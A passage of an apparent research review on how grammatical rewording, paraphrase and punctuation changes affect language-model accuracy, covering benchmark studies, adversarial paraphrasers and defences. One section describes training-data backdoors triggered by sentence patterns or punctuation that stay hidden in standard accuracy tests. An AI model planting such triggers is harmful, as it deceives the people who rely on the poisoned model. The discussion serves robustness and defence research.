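The Maslow item suggests one reason to doubt the size of the gap on MMLU. The rewriting model was told to keep technical terms, but it changed "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which isn't the name of anything. It also changed another option, "Expectancy-value", which names a theory too, to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knew Maslow's theory could probably still find the answer, but would have to decode the options first. The two versions are therefore not equivalent in the way that an active and a passive sentence are.

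SQuAD offers a partial check, because the model was instructed to leave the answer in the passage unchanged when writing the synonym version. The gap between synonyms and grammar was about 6 points on MMLU but only 0.7 points on SQuAD. On the measure that compares meanings, the published scores give average losses of 1.8 points for synonyms and 1.7 for grammar. This is what one would expect if damaged terminology caused the large drop on MMLU, but it isn't proof, because the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

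The two kinds of edit also change different amounts of text. Almost any sentence has words with synonyms, and the synonym version altered the answer options as well. A grammatical rewrite needs a suitable main clause, which a question made of sentence fragments may lack. Kostić and colleagues don't report how many questions the grammatical pipeline changed. If it changed only half of MMLU, the average loss on those questions would be about 3.3 points instead of 1.64.

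Romanou and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found no advantage for grammar. They had GPT-4o reword the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, by changing the words, changing the syntax, or paraphrasing freely. Three annotators rated a sample of the paraphrases, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows average accuracy without solved examples in the prompt, first on the original questions and then as the number of points lost with each kind of paraphrase.

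| Model | Original accuracy | Syntax | Words | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 0.38 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 5.66 | 4.83 | 4.55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71% | 1.18 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67% | −2.37 | −1.92 | −2.14 |
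| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | −1.78 | −2.73 | −3.23 |

In seven of the eight models, changing the syntax had a slightly worse effect than changing the words. The differences are too small to show that grammar matters more, but they don't support the idea that synonyms are several times as harmful as syntax changes. Changing the words may have done so little damage here because GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, apparently without changing the answer options.

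GPT-5 lost more than the other models, but its weakness doesn't seem specific to grammar. It also lost 3.7 points when the researchers put spaces around the punctuation, and 4.0 when they added a persona to the prompt. Its loss from the worst of the three kinds of paraphrase is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points, because the effect varied so much between the six benchmarks. The corresponding interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 0 to 1.5 points.

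The two Llama 3.1 models did better on all three kinds of paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may make questions easier by putting them into more standard language. This could hide some of the harm from changing the grammar, as could Llama's rewrites in the other study. With solved examples in the prompt, however, Llama 3.1 70B lost 4.3 points when the syntax changed and 3.8 when the words changed.

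*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* includes a smaller fill-in-the-blank test, on which the unmodified model lost just under 4 points. This test had no synonym version, so it can't resolve the question.

Kostić and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract understanding of grammar. A small drop in performance after a grammatical edit doesn't show this, because a model that understood the grammar perfectly would also lose little. Distinguishing reliance on word patterns from understanding of grammar requires rewrites that reverse who did what, like those in HANS and PAWS, and this experiment included none.

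### What the average can hide

The published results pool all eight rewrites, so they don't show how much the passive contributed. Some of the rewrites probably make a sentence easier, and those gains could offset losses from others. For example, turning "The committee rejected which proposal?" into "Which proposal did the committee reject?" produces the more usual form, while the opposite rewrite produces a form that people mostly use in quizzes or to express surprise. The study didn't test moving a time phrase or changing only the punctuation.

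The rules also let through some sentences that have no faithful rewrite. They exclude "have" from the passive, but not "resemble", "cost" or sentences with two quantifiers. The rule for reversing extraposition applies to sentences with "it" as the subject and a clause as the complement. This includes "It shows that sugar dissolves", where "it" refers to an experiment. Moving the clause to the front would give "That sugar dissolves shows", which is not a sentence. The language model that writes the new version may fix such problems, but Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the results. If some rewrites are faulty, the effect of a faithful rewrite is probably even smaller than 1.64 points.

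Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the questions and was also one of the 23 models tested, but there is no sign that it benefited from answering questions in its own wording. Its MMLU score fell by 1.6 points with grammar changes and 9.3 with synonyms, close to the losses of other models with similar scores.

### Could rewriting break the SQuAD answers?

SQuAD scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, which is a string of words from the original passage. The synonym version protected that string, but Kostić and colleagues mention no such protection for the grammatical version. If the pipeline rewrote the passage, it could have broken up some of the reference answers.

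Suppose the reference answer is "the court upheld the ban" and the edited passage reads "the ban was upheld by the court". A model that copies the new wording gives a correct answer but gets no credit for an exact match. F1 is more forgiving. If the scoring ignores "the", all three words of the reference appear among the five words of the answer, so precision is 3/5 and recall is 1:

F1 = 2 × (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 + 1) = 0.75

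Breaking answers in this way would therefore lower the exact-match score by about four times as much as F1. In the published results, grammatical edits lower both scores by an average of 2.7 points, so broken answers can't explain much of the loss. Many SQuAD answers are names, dates or short noun phrases, and changing a sentence from active to passive moves these without altering them. Checking whether each reference answer still appears in the edited passage would show how many answers the edits broke.

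### Are larger models more fragile?

Kostić and colleagues report that grammatical edits hurt the performance of larger models more on MMLU and less on SQuAD. The correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and its drop in performance was 0.72 on MMLU and −0.79 on SQuAD. They infer that size doesn't make models robust in general and can make them more fragile.

The MMLU correlation depends almost entirely on three very small models. Guessing among four options gives 25%. On the original questions, Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3%, Llama 3.2 1B 25.7% and Gemma 3 1B 38.8%. A model that is already guessing has no knowledge for an edit to disrupt, so its score can hardly fall. Without these three models, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is close to zero on MMLU, but still about −0.6 on SQuAD, where the small models' scores had more room to fall.

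The evidence better supports the view that size helps when a model has to find an answer in a restructured passage, but makes little difference on MMLU once a model can do the task at all. The eight models that Romanou and colleagues tested don't show a clear trend with size either. In the Qwen3 family, the loss from changed syntax fell from 1.2 points at 4 billion parameters to 0.5 at 32 billion, but both Llama 3.1 models scored higher with the changed syntax.

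### The worst of several rewordings

All the losses described so far are average-case drops, since nobody chose the rewrites to fool a particular model. The number of rewrites an attacker could try grows with the length of the text. If each sentence allows one rewrite, the two-sentence Maslow item has four versions, including the original, and a ten-sentence passage has 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

No one appears to have published a worst-case test of large language models that uses only grammatical edits. The nearest evidence comes from tests that use general paraphrases. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions in many wordings. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following hints such as changing the voice, reordering the clauses, using synonyms or adopting a casual tone. The table gives results for some of the models on TruthfulQA,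 a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The average includes the original wording.

| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right on every wording | Right on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% | 87.6% |
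| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 28.8% | 15.3% | 47.8% |

Rewording the questions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by only 2.6 points on average, but by 17.8 points in the worst case. Some wrong answers became right, which hid much of the instability. On 9.1% of the questions, one of its most common answer across the wordings and its answer to the original was right and the other wrong, although the two sets of answers differed in accuracy by only 1.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap between Qwen3 32B's original and worst-case accuracy from 21 points to 12.

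Some of the worst-case loss may come from faulty paraphrases. A language model and an inference classifier both had to accept each paraphrase, and human annotators agreed with this automatic check on 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs they examined. But even a low error rate matters when one failed paraphrase is enough to fail the question. If 2% of paraphrases changed the question and each question had eight, about 15% of the questions would have at least one faulty version. A faulty version won't always change the answer, so this can explain only part of the loss.

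These results also can't replace a test of grammar, because one of the filters excludes edits that change grammar and little else. Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase whose word overlap with the original was at least 80% of the shorter text. The passive sentence "The proposal was rejected by the committee on Monday" contains every word of its active version, so the filter would discard it.

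An attacker can find paraphrases that cause more errors than ordinary ones. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write such paraphrases. Training rewarded a paraphrase only if another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that it kept the original meaning. The reward was higher for variety and, in the second stage, for wrong answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers then tested the paraphrases on other models, including GPT-5, and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

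With the stronger of two versions of the paraphraser, GPT-5 gave these results:

| Questions | Original accuracy | Correct answers lost to one paraphrase | Correct answers lost to the worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 54.9% | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| PopQA | 69.5% | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 82.8% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

Each paraphrase had a 9.9% chance of making GPT-5 miss a SimpleQuestions item it had originally answered correctly, and at least one of five paraphrases did so for 26.0% of these items. That figure would have been about 41% if the paraphrases had succeeded independently, so they often succeeded or failed on the same questions. Weaker models lost far more of their correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B, the model the paraphraser had trained against, lost between 82% and 87% when an answer counted as lost if any of the five paraphrases caused an error.

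DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, both in training and in the final test. A paraphraser trained with one judge may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes, so some paraphrases counted as equivalent may have changed the meaning. An independent model or human raters would give a more reliable figure. Because the training rewarded varied wording, these losses again combine the effects of vocabulary and grammar.

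Studies that call their edits "syntactic" may also change the words. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges often gave different verdicts when their instructions were replaced with "syntactic variants". But two variants shared, on average, only 38% of their combined vocabulary. By comparison, the active and passive committee sentences share six of eight distinct words, or 75%.

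### The newest models

The strongest models in the main study include Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120b, both from 2025 and now well behind today's best models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, also from 2025, are the most capable models with published results for grammatical rewrites. No one appears to have published such a test for a model released in the second half of 2026.

Recent work on free paraphrase leaves this question open. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, includes a check with 262 reworded prompts, which found no statistically reliable change in how often four models prioritized the subject of a scenario. But the choices had no correct answer, and the rewording wasn't limited to grammar.

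Newer models may well lose less accuracy, since models with more knowledge and better reasoning give fewer answers that a small edit could change. But the improvement may be uneven. In the logic tests described earlier, GPT-5.2 changed its answers more than twice as often as Claude 4.5 Sonnet when the premises were reordered. Kostić and colleagues have released their edited benchmarks and code, so anyone with access to a newer model could repeat the comparison. Strong models make few errors on SQuAD and MMLU, however, so a harder benchmark would be more informative.

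## Why does a model's answer depend on grammatical form?

The best-supported explanation is that models learn associations between the form of a sentence and the answers that go with it. When researchers change the training data, the model's answers change too. Similar experiments show that the rarity of a construction affects the probability a model assigns to it and how well a parser handles it. However, the evidence that rarity causes errors in large language models comes mostly from correlations and uncontrolled tests. Some researchers have also intervened inside models, but those results are only weakly linked to wrong answers.

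### Rare constructions

The passive is less common than the active, but it isn't rare. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* cites a figure of about one utterance in ten. For written text, the ratio depends on which active uses are counted. Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, found about ten active uses of ordinary action verbs for each passive one in a model's training text, but they counted every use that wasn't passive as active, even those without an object, such as "prices dropped". Their later study counted only active sentences with an object and found a ratio between 2.9 and 3.8 for four action verbs. Such training text contains many passives, which may be why switching voice usually lowers a model's scores by only a few points.

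Frequency still affects a model's predictions. Leong and Linzen found a weak correlation between how often a verb occurs in the passive and how acceptable a model rates its passive. The correlation alone can't show that frequency is the cause, because verbs such as "last" and "cost" also have meanings that fit poorly in the passive.

The later study therefore changed the training text. The researchers took verbs that work well in the passive and deleted passive sentences until these verbs' passives were as rare, relative to their actives, as those of "last", "cost" or "resemble". Models trained on the altered text gave the passives of these verbs a lower probability relative to the actives. But frequency explained only part of the difference between the two groups of verbs, and a separate experiment showed that meaning also contributes. Familiar word sequences aren't the whole explanation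 either. A simple model based only on the frequencies of sequences of up to three words predicted people's judgments with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.91 for the neural models.

A less probable sentence doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. The Hindi parsing experiment described earlier is better evidence about errors, because adding reordered news sentences to the training data raised accuracy on film dialogue by almost 10 points. The equivalent test on a large language model would require expensive retraining.

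An easier test could use the edited benchmarks from Kostić and colleagues, whose rewrites switch voice in both directions. If models make errors because a grammatical form is rare, changing passive sentences to active should lower accuracy less than changing active sentences to passive. The published results combine the two directions, so they can't show whether it does.

### Maths problems in familiar forms

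Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, argue that language models often fail on maths problems because the sentences have an unfamiliar structure. They tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of school maths problems. Their first piece of evidence is a correlation between errors and a score for grammatical complexity:

score = (integration / content words) + (peak storage / length) + content words

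"Content words" here means the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs. Integration adds up the number of these words between each word and its head. Storage counts the grammatical expectations still open at a given point, such as a subject whose verb has not yet appeared.

On GSM8K, the questions that models got wrong scored 25.4 to 29.0 on average, compared with 22.2 to 23.9 for those they got right. The score's last term is a count that grows with the length of the question, although Williamson and colleagues call the score independent of length. That term is 5 for "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", and it probably makes up most of the score for a typical problem. Longer problems also tend to need more steps, so the correlation between scores and wrong answers may have little to do with grammar.

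In their second experiment, for each question that a model got wrong, a program found a correctly answered question with a similar dependency tree. Llama 3 8B then rewrote the failed question to match that question's grammatical form, and the original model answered it again. The table gives the results on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Questions recovered | Share of errors recovered |
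|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 7B | 24.0% | 35.7% | 154 | 15% |
| Gemma 7B | 37.8% | 46.0% | 109 | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3% | 59.7% | 151 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 83.2% | 103 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5% | 88.9% | 57 | 28% |

Accuracy could only rise in this experiment, because the program didn't change the questions the model had answered correctly. Any edit that makes an unsure model change its answers will correct some errors and create others, and this design counts only the corrections. In the ArithmAttack experiment described earlier, stray punctuation turned about 7% of all GSM8K problems from wrong to right for Llama 3.1 8B. The familiar sentence forms did the same for 7.8% with Llama 3 8B. The models and prompts differ slightly, but random punctuation doesn't make problems more familiar, so familiarity may not explain the 7.8% either.

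The rewriting may also have simplified the content of the questions as well as their grammar. One problem originally began with Luke spending time at the beach and noticing something about his sandcastles. The new version starts with the facts that the sandcastle has four levels and that each has half the area of the one below. One annotator judged that all ten rewritten questions they checked kept their meaning, but ten is a small sample.

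Williamson and colleagues outline a better experiment that they didn't have time to run. A program would rewrite every complex question, whether or not the model got it right. Including an ordinary paraphrase that doesn't imitate a familiar form would also help.

### Associations between form and topic

A common sentence pattern can also mislead a model if the training data links it to one kind of answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) calls these patterns *syntactic templates* and defines them as sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" both to this question and to a nonsense question with the same pattern, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

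To control what a model had learned, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 sentences about facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's author, had its own pattern. For example, facts about countries used the wording "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The researchers then tested each fact in its usual pattern and in another topic's pattern. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' accuracy in the usual pattern, then in the mismatched one.

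| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms, same pattern | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms, same pattern | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words, same pattern | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase, different pattern | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

The drops of 37 to 54 points in the first three rows show that phrasing strongly influenced the answers, but not that the models responded to grammar alone. Accuracy was only 13% to 24% on random words arranged in the right pattern, so the pattern wasn't enough by itself. The two larger models also did fairly well on paraphrases that didn't follow the pattern.

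High accuracy with antonyms is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of these sentences keep their meaning after the substitution. For example, to "lack a superficial detachment" from something means, if anything, to be associated with it.

Ambiguity in the test sentences can also explain the errors. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote sentences that don't specify which fact should complete them. Given "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", a model answered "province" instead of "Spain". It had learned to rely on this wording, which in training always came before the category something belongs to, and nothing else in the sentence indicates that the expected answer is a country. The experiment shows that grammatical form can determine the answer when the meaning allows several, but not how often form overrides the meaning of a clear question.

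Shaib and colleagues also tested released models with instructions from FlanV2, a public collection of training tasks. They sorted input-instruction pairs by whether the model answered correctly, then replaced words in the instructions with synonyms. On a tweet sentiment task, GPT-4o was right after the synonym swap on 69% of the pairs it had previously got right and 36% of those it had got wrong. OLMo 2 7B scored 85% and 48% respectively, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both groups.

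This method would produce a gap even if grammar had no effect. A synonym changes an instruction only slightly, so a model will usually do better on combinations where it succeeded before, whatever caused its earlier failures. The groups also seem to have been very small. GPT-4o-mini scored 100%, 50%, 25% and 88% on the four rewordings of its successful combinations. Allowing for rounding, these are all multiples of one eighth, which is consistent with a group of eight.

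Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. They also report that associations between form and topic can make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Associations planted on purpose

Someone who can tamper with a model's training data can deliberately create an association, so that the model behaves normally on most text but gives a chosen answer whenever a hidden trigger appears. Researchers call this a *backdoor*. Backdoors differ from syntactic alteration attacks, which edit only the input, but they are useful evidence here because the researchers know which association they planted.

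*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor triggered by a sentence pattern that opens with a subordinate clause, as in "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The trigger controlled the output of text classifiers in over 90% of cases, and in some tests nearly 100%. Researchers still use this backdoor to test defences, for example in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026).

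Some of those sentences might have made an untampered model give the attacker's chosen answer too. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* by giving the same rewritten sentences to models trained on clean data. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer.

| Task | Model | Clean training data | Tampered training data |
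|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LSTM | 47.6% | 93.1% |
| Film reviews | BERT | 25.5% | 98.2% |
| Offensive language | LSTM | 5.3% | 98.4% |
| Offensive language | BERT | 3.8% | 99.2% |
| News topics | LSTM | 4.8% | 98.5% |
| News topics | BERT | 6.0% | 94.1% |

On two of the three tasks, the planted association explains nearly all of the effect. On film reviews, the rewriting also had some effect by itself. When Shen and colleagues inserted rare words instead of restructuring the reviews, the clean BERT model gave the chosen answer only 8.9% of the time. Restructuring seems to have raised that rate by about 17 points, although some of the new answers may be right because the rewriting changed the review's sentiment.

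Shen and colleagues conclude that the trigger is not the main reason why backdoors of this kind succeed. This fits their results for triggers based on writing style, such as that of poetry or the Bible, but not their results for sentence patterns. With the style triggers, clean models already gave the attacker's chosen answer 79% to 91% of the time.

It is unclear whether the models recognised the sentence pattern or the clumsy English of the program that produced it. Qi and colleagues used SCPN, a 2018 paraphrase network that often garbles sentences. *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 5.2 grammatical errors in news texts rewritten this way, compared with 1.2 in the originals. A text about how companies "keep tabs on travel entertainment expenses" became one in which "the very important companies are required".

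Sheng and colleagues' backdoor, PuncAttack, largely avoids this problem. Its trigger is a particular combination of punctuation marks, and the words stay the same. On news, toxic comments and film reviews, the trigger controlled the answers of BERT and RoBERTa at least 99.5% of the time and those of an LSTM 95% to 99.9% of the time. BERT's accuracy on ordinary text changed by less than half a point. A model can therefore learn to base its answer on punctuation and still appear normal in standard accuracy tests.

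Planted associations show what a model can learn from data in which form predicts the answer almost perfectly, but not how strong such associations are in ordinary training data. The lexical-overlap shortcut discussed earlier arose without tampering, but it depends on shared words more than on grammar.

### Attention in active and passive sentences

Looking inside a model might show where a change of form starts to matter. In *Spectral Archaeology*, Noël (2026) examined whether switching to the passive breaks up the connections between tokens in *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. The study covers 12 models and 10 languages.

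Noël treats the tokens in each layer as points in a network, joined by links whose strength depends on the attention between them. If W is the table of link strengths and D lists each token's total on its diagonal, the *Laplacian* of the network is:

L = D − W

Its second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, measures how well connected the network is. It is zero when some tokens have no connection to the rest, and low when cutting a few weak links would split the network. For two tokens joined by a link of strength w, λ₂ = 2w.

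In Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, λ₂ in the second layer was about 0.90 for active English sentences and 0.14 for passive ones. Moving an adverbial to the front or using the dative alternation lowered it less, to about 0.29. Phi-3.5-mini showed nearly the same drop for passive sentences.

No other model showed this collapse. In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the average change in connectivity over layers 2 to 5 was at most 0.05 in every language, and the earlier and later Phi models showed almost no change in English. The collapse therefore can't be the general reason why grammatical edits cause errors. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, lost 2 points on MMLU after the grammatical edits of Kostić and colleagues, but its connectivity did not change with the passive.

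Noël also removed the second layer of Phi-3. This lowered the connectivity of active sentences to the level of passive ones, so that layer helps create that connectivity. In another test, Noël added the average difference between active and passive representations back into the layer. This restored 36% of the lost connectivity and lowered the model's perplexity by 9.5%, meaning it predicted text better.

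But the same treatment lowered perplexity by 20% in Mistral and 27% in Llama, which had lost almost no connectivity. Noël proposes that it repairs Phi-3 and makes the other models more confident. A simpler reading is that the benefit has little to do with connectivity. In one example sentence, step-by-step prompting produced the lowest connectivity of all, about 0.02, and good predictions.

The link to the model's behaviour is only a correlation. Across the ten languages, Phi-3's change in connectivity correlated at −0.98 with a measure of how much harder the passive was for the model. But English is an extreme outlier, with an average change of −0.62 while the other nine languages all lie between −0.06 and zero, and one such point can produce a very high correlation almost by itself. The correlation was weaker for Qwen2.5 7B (−0.63) and Llama 3.2 3B (−0.14).

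The size of the collapse is also uncertain. Noël's robustness check gives an average drop of 0.18 for standard passives, far less than in the main results. Noël reports 200 sentence pairs per language in the main text but 20 in the appendix.

Noël attributes the collapse to a change in training between Phi-2 and Phi-3, from mostly code to conversation. Noël acknowledges that testing this would require training the same architecture on different mixtures of data.

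### Punctuation marks as storage

Punctuation edits might matter because models store information about the preceding words in the punctuation marks. The token-shift explanation instead concerns the position of the other words. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested the storage idea in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, using GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model. They fine-tuned all three to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

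At one layer at a time, the researchers replaced the internal values of chosen tokens with zeros:

- Full stops and question marks are *necessary* at a layer if erasing only their values makes accuracy collapse.
- They are *sufficient* if accuracy stays high when the researchers erase the values of every other token.

Punctuation marks were both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, in 1 of DeepSeek's 24, and in none of Gemma's. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone held enough information to answer the question.

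A second intervention tested whether a full stop carries the content of its sentence. Chauhan and colleagues replaced a model's internal values at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with those from the first full stop of another text, after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the answers matched the transplanted sentence about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4 and about 20% at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but was very small in Gemma.

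These interventions show that some models gather information at punctuation marks. But the question mark may matter simply because it comes at the end of the prompt. Models of this type usually produce their answer from the last token, so any symbol there would probably become important in the later layers.

Erasing a mark's internal values is also a much harsher edit than deleting the mark from the text. After a deletion, the model processes the sentence without the mark and can store the information at another token. BERT, a different type of model, lost less than 2 points in the earlier experiment that removed all punctuation from the test sentences. Repeating the transplant on text without full stops, using the last word of each sentence, would show whether the information moves to that word.

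## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

No defence tested so far appears to make a model reliably robust to restructured sentences without a substantial drawback. Extra training examples taught BERT to use word order, but also made it reject many passive sentences that kept the original meaning. Voting over the model's answers to several wordings makes the result more stable, but takes several times as many model calls. A mathematical guarantee exists for word reordering, but it doesn't cover changes to the passive voice. Much of the evidence comes from tests of other edits, such as synonym swaps and changes to a prompt's layout.

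### Training on restructured examples

If models learn from their training data which forms go with which answers, the most direct remedy is to add examples in which the form is misleading. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tried this on BERT, which had failed the HANS tests by accepting almost any hypothesis made of the premise's words. They wanted to know whether BERT lacked the necessary grammar or just hadn't learned to use it for inference. If BERT already had the grammar, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and the improvement should extend to other constructions.

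Researchers used a program to rewrite sentences from the inference dataset MNLI in two ways. *Inversion* swaps subject and object, so "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", which doesn't follow from the original. The second method puts the sentence in the passive, either keeping the roles, so that the new sentence follows from the original, or reversing them, so that it doesn't. The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 of the resulting sentence pairs to a training set of 297,000.

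Inversion worked much better. On HANS pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 71% with 405 inversions and 73% with 1,215. Its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The table shows how inversions affected results on individual constructions.

| HANS pairs | Correct answer | No extra examples | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
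| Subject and object swapped | does not follow | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Premise with a prepositional phrase | does not follow | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Premise with a relative clause | does not follow | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Passive premise, roles reversed | does not follow | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Passive premise, roles kept | follows | 100% | 99% | 67% | 67% |

The gain spread to prepositional phrases and relative clauses, which supports the idea that BERT already had some of the grammar it needed. It hardly spread to passives. Adding 1,215 passives didn't help either, and BERT then got only 1% of the role-reversed pairs right. Min and colleagues suggest that a model may learn from the word "by" to check word order only when that word is present.

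The last row shows a loss that matters more here than the gain. An attacker would use faithful passives, and the share BERT accepted fell from all of them to two thirds. Averaged over the two passive rows, its accuracy fell from about 50% to 40%, which is worse than guessing. The MNLI score didn't change, so checking it alone would have missed the drop. A mixture of 405 inversions and passives did less damage. Over all the word-sharing pairs, it raised accuracy to 64% where the hypothesis doesn't follow and kept it at 92% where it does. Inversions alone gave 71% and 77%.

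Kim and colleagues had more success with passives, but they tested their models on the same kind of sentence they had trained them on. The retraining on SCPN's paraphrases has the same limitation.

### Penalising inconsistent answers

*Consistency training* adds a penalty when a model treats two equivalent inputs differently. In a version called PPCL, the model sees an original text x and a paraphrase x′ with the same correct answer, and training minimises this loss:

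L = λ₁·CE(x) + λ₂·CE(x′) + λ₃·JS(p, p′)

The two cross-entropy (CE) terms are the usual penalties for giving the correct answer a low probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) compares the probabilities p and p′ that the model gives to its possible outputs for the two texts, and is zero when p and p′ are identical. The weights λ set the balance between the terms.

PPCL's extra term seems to add little compared with simply training on many wordings of each task. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared the two approaches by fine-tuning four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others, from tasks the models hadn't seen. The most reliable method, which PPCL rarely beat, was to use several prompt templates but only one in each training batch. For Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the worst template's ROUGE-L score, which measures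 overlap with a reference answer, from 0.210 to 0.363.

Sadrieh and Štefánik traced the failure to poor generalisation. On familiar tasks, both Llama models gave more consistent outputs with PPCL than with any other method. On new tasks, Llama 3.2 1B was less consistent with PPCL than with any other method that used several templates. With every method, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40% to 57% of performance. Those templates differ in far more than grammar, so the gap between active and passive wording would presumably be much smaller. Training is needed only once, but on Llama 3.1 8B several methods significantly lowered the worst template's score.

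Consistency training can also work without labelled data. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) have the model answer each question in several formats and treat an answer as correct if more than half of the formats agree on it. Training then pulls the other formats towards the ones that chose this answer confidently, and skips questions with no majority. Over 11 datasets, agreement between formats rose by 11.6% and the average F1 score by 8.9%. The method relies on the model repeating correct answers more consistently than wrong ones. When the majority answer is wrong, training spreads the error to the other formats. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that a related method sometimes produced answers that were consistent but wrong.

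The choice of paraphrases may also matter. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the difficult paraphrases from their attack, the model failed less often across rewordings, although its factual knowledge didn't seem to grow.

### Comparing fixes for prompts

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) is the broadest comparison of defences for language models, covering eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Despite the title, the edits changed the prompt's layout, such as capital letters, separators and option numbering. For each defence, the researchers measured the *spread*, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats, and compared it with the spread for an ordinary prompt with two solved examples.

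| Method | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | almost no computation, but needs the model's probabilities |
| Averaging over five formats | 4 of 8 | five runs per question and lower accuracy |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 of 8 (and larger on 1) | training, with much higher accuracy on similar tasks |

Adding a consistency penalty to the fine-tuning gave a larger spread and lower accuracy than varied formats alone.

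Batch calibration corrects a lean towards one answer. For each possible answer y, it takes the average log-probability over a batch of B questions and subtracts it:

score(y) = log p(y | x) − (1/B) Σᵢ log p(y | xᵢ)

If a format makes a model say "yes" too often, "yes" has a high average score across the batch, so batch calibration lowers it more. This raised accuracy on all eight models, but the method assumes that the correct answers are fairly evenly divided. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct in 90% of cases, batch calibration suffered more than any other method because it was correcting a preference for the answer that was usually right. It probably wouldn't help much with grammatical edits, because putting one question in the passive shifts only that question's answer, whereas a layout affects every question in the batch in a similar way.

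An even simpler change is to pick the answer option with the highest probability instead of having the model write out its answer. For Gemma 2 9B, this raised typical accuracy from 55% to 66% and cut the standard deviation across formats from 16 points to 1.5.

### Voting over several wordings

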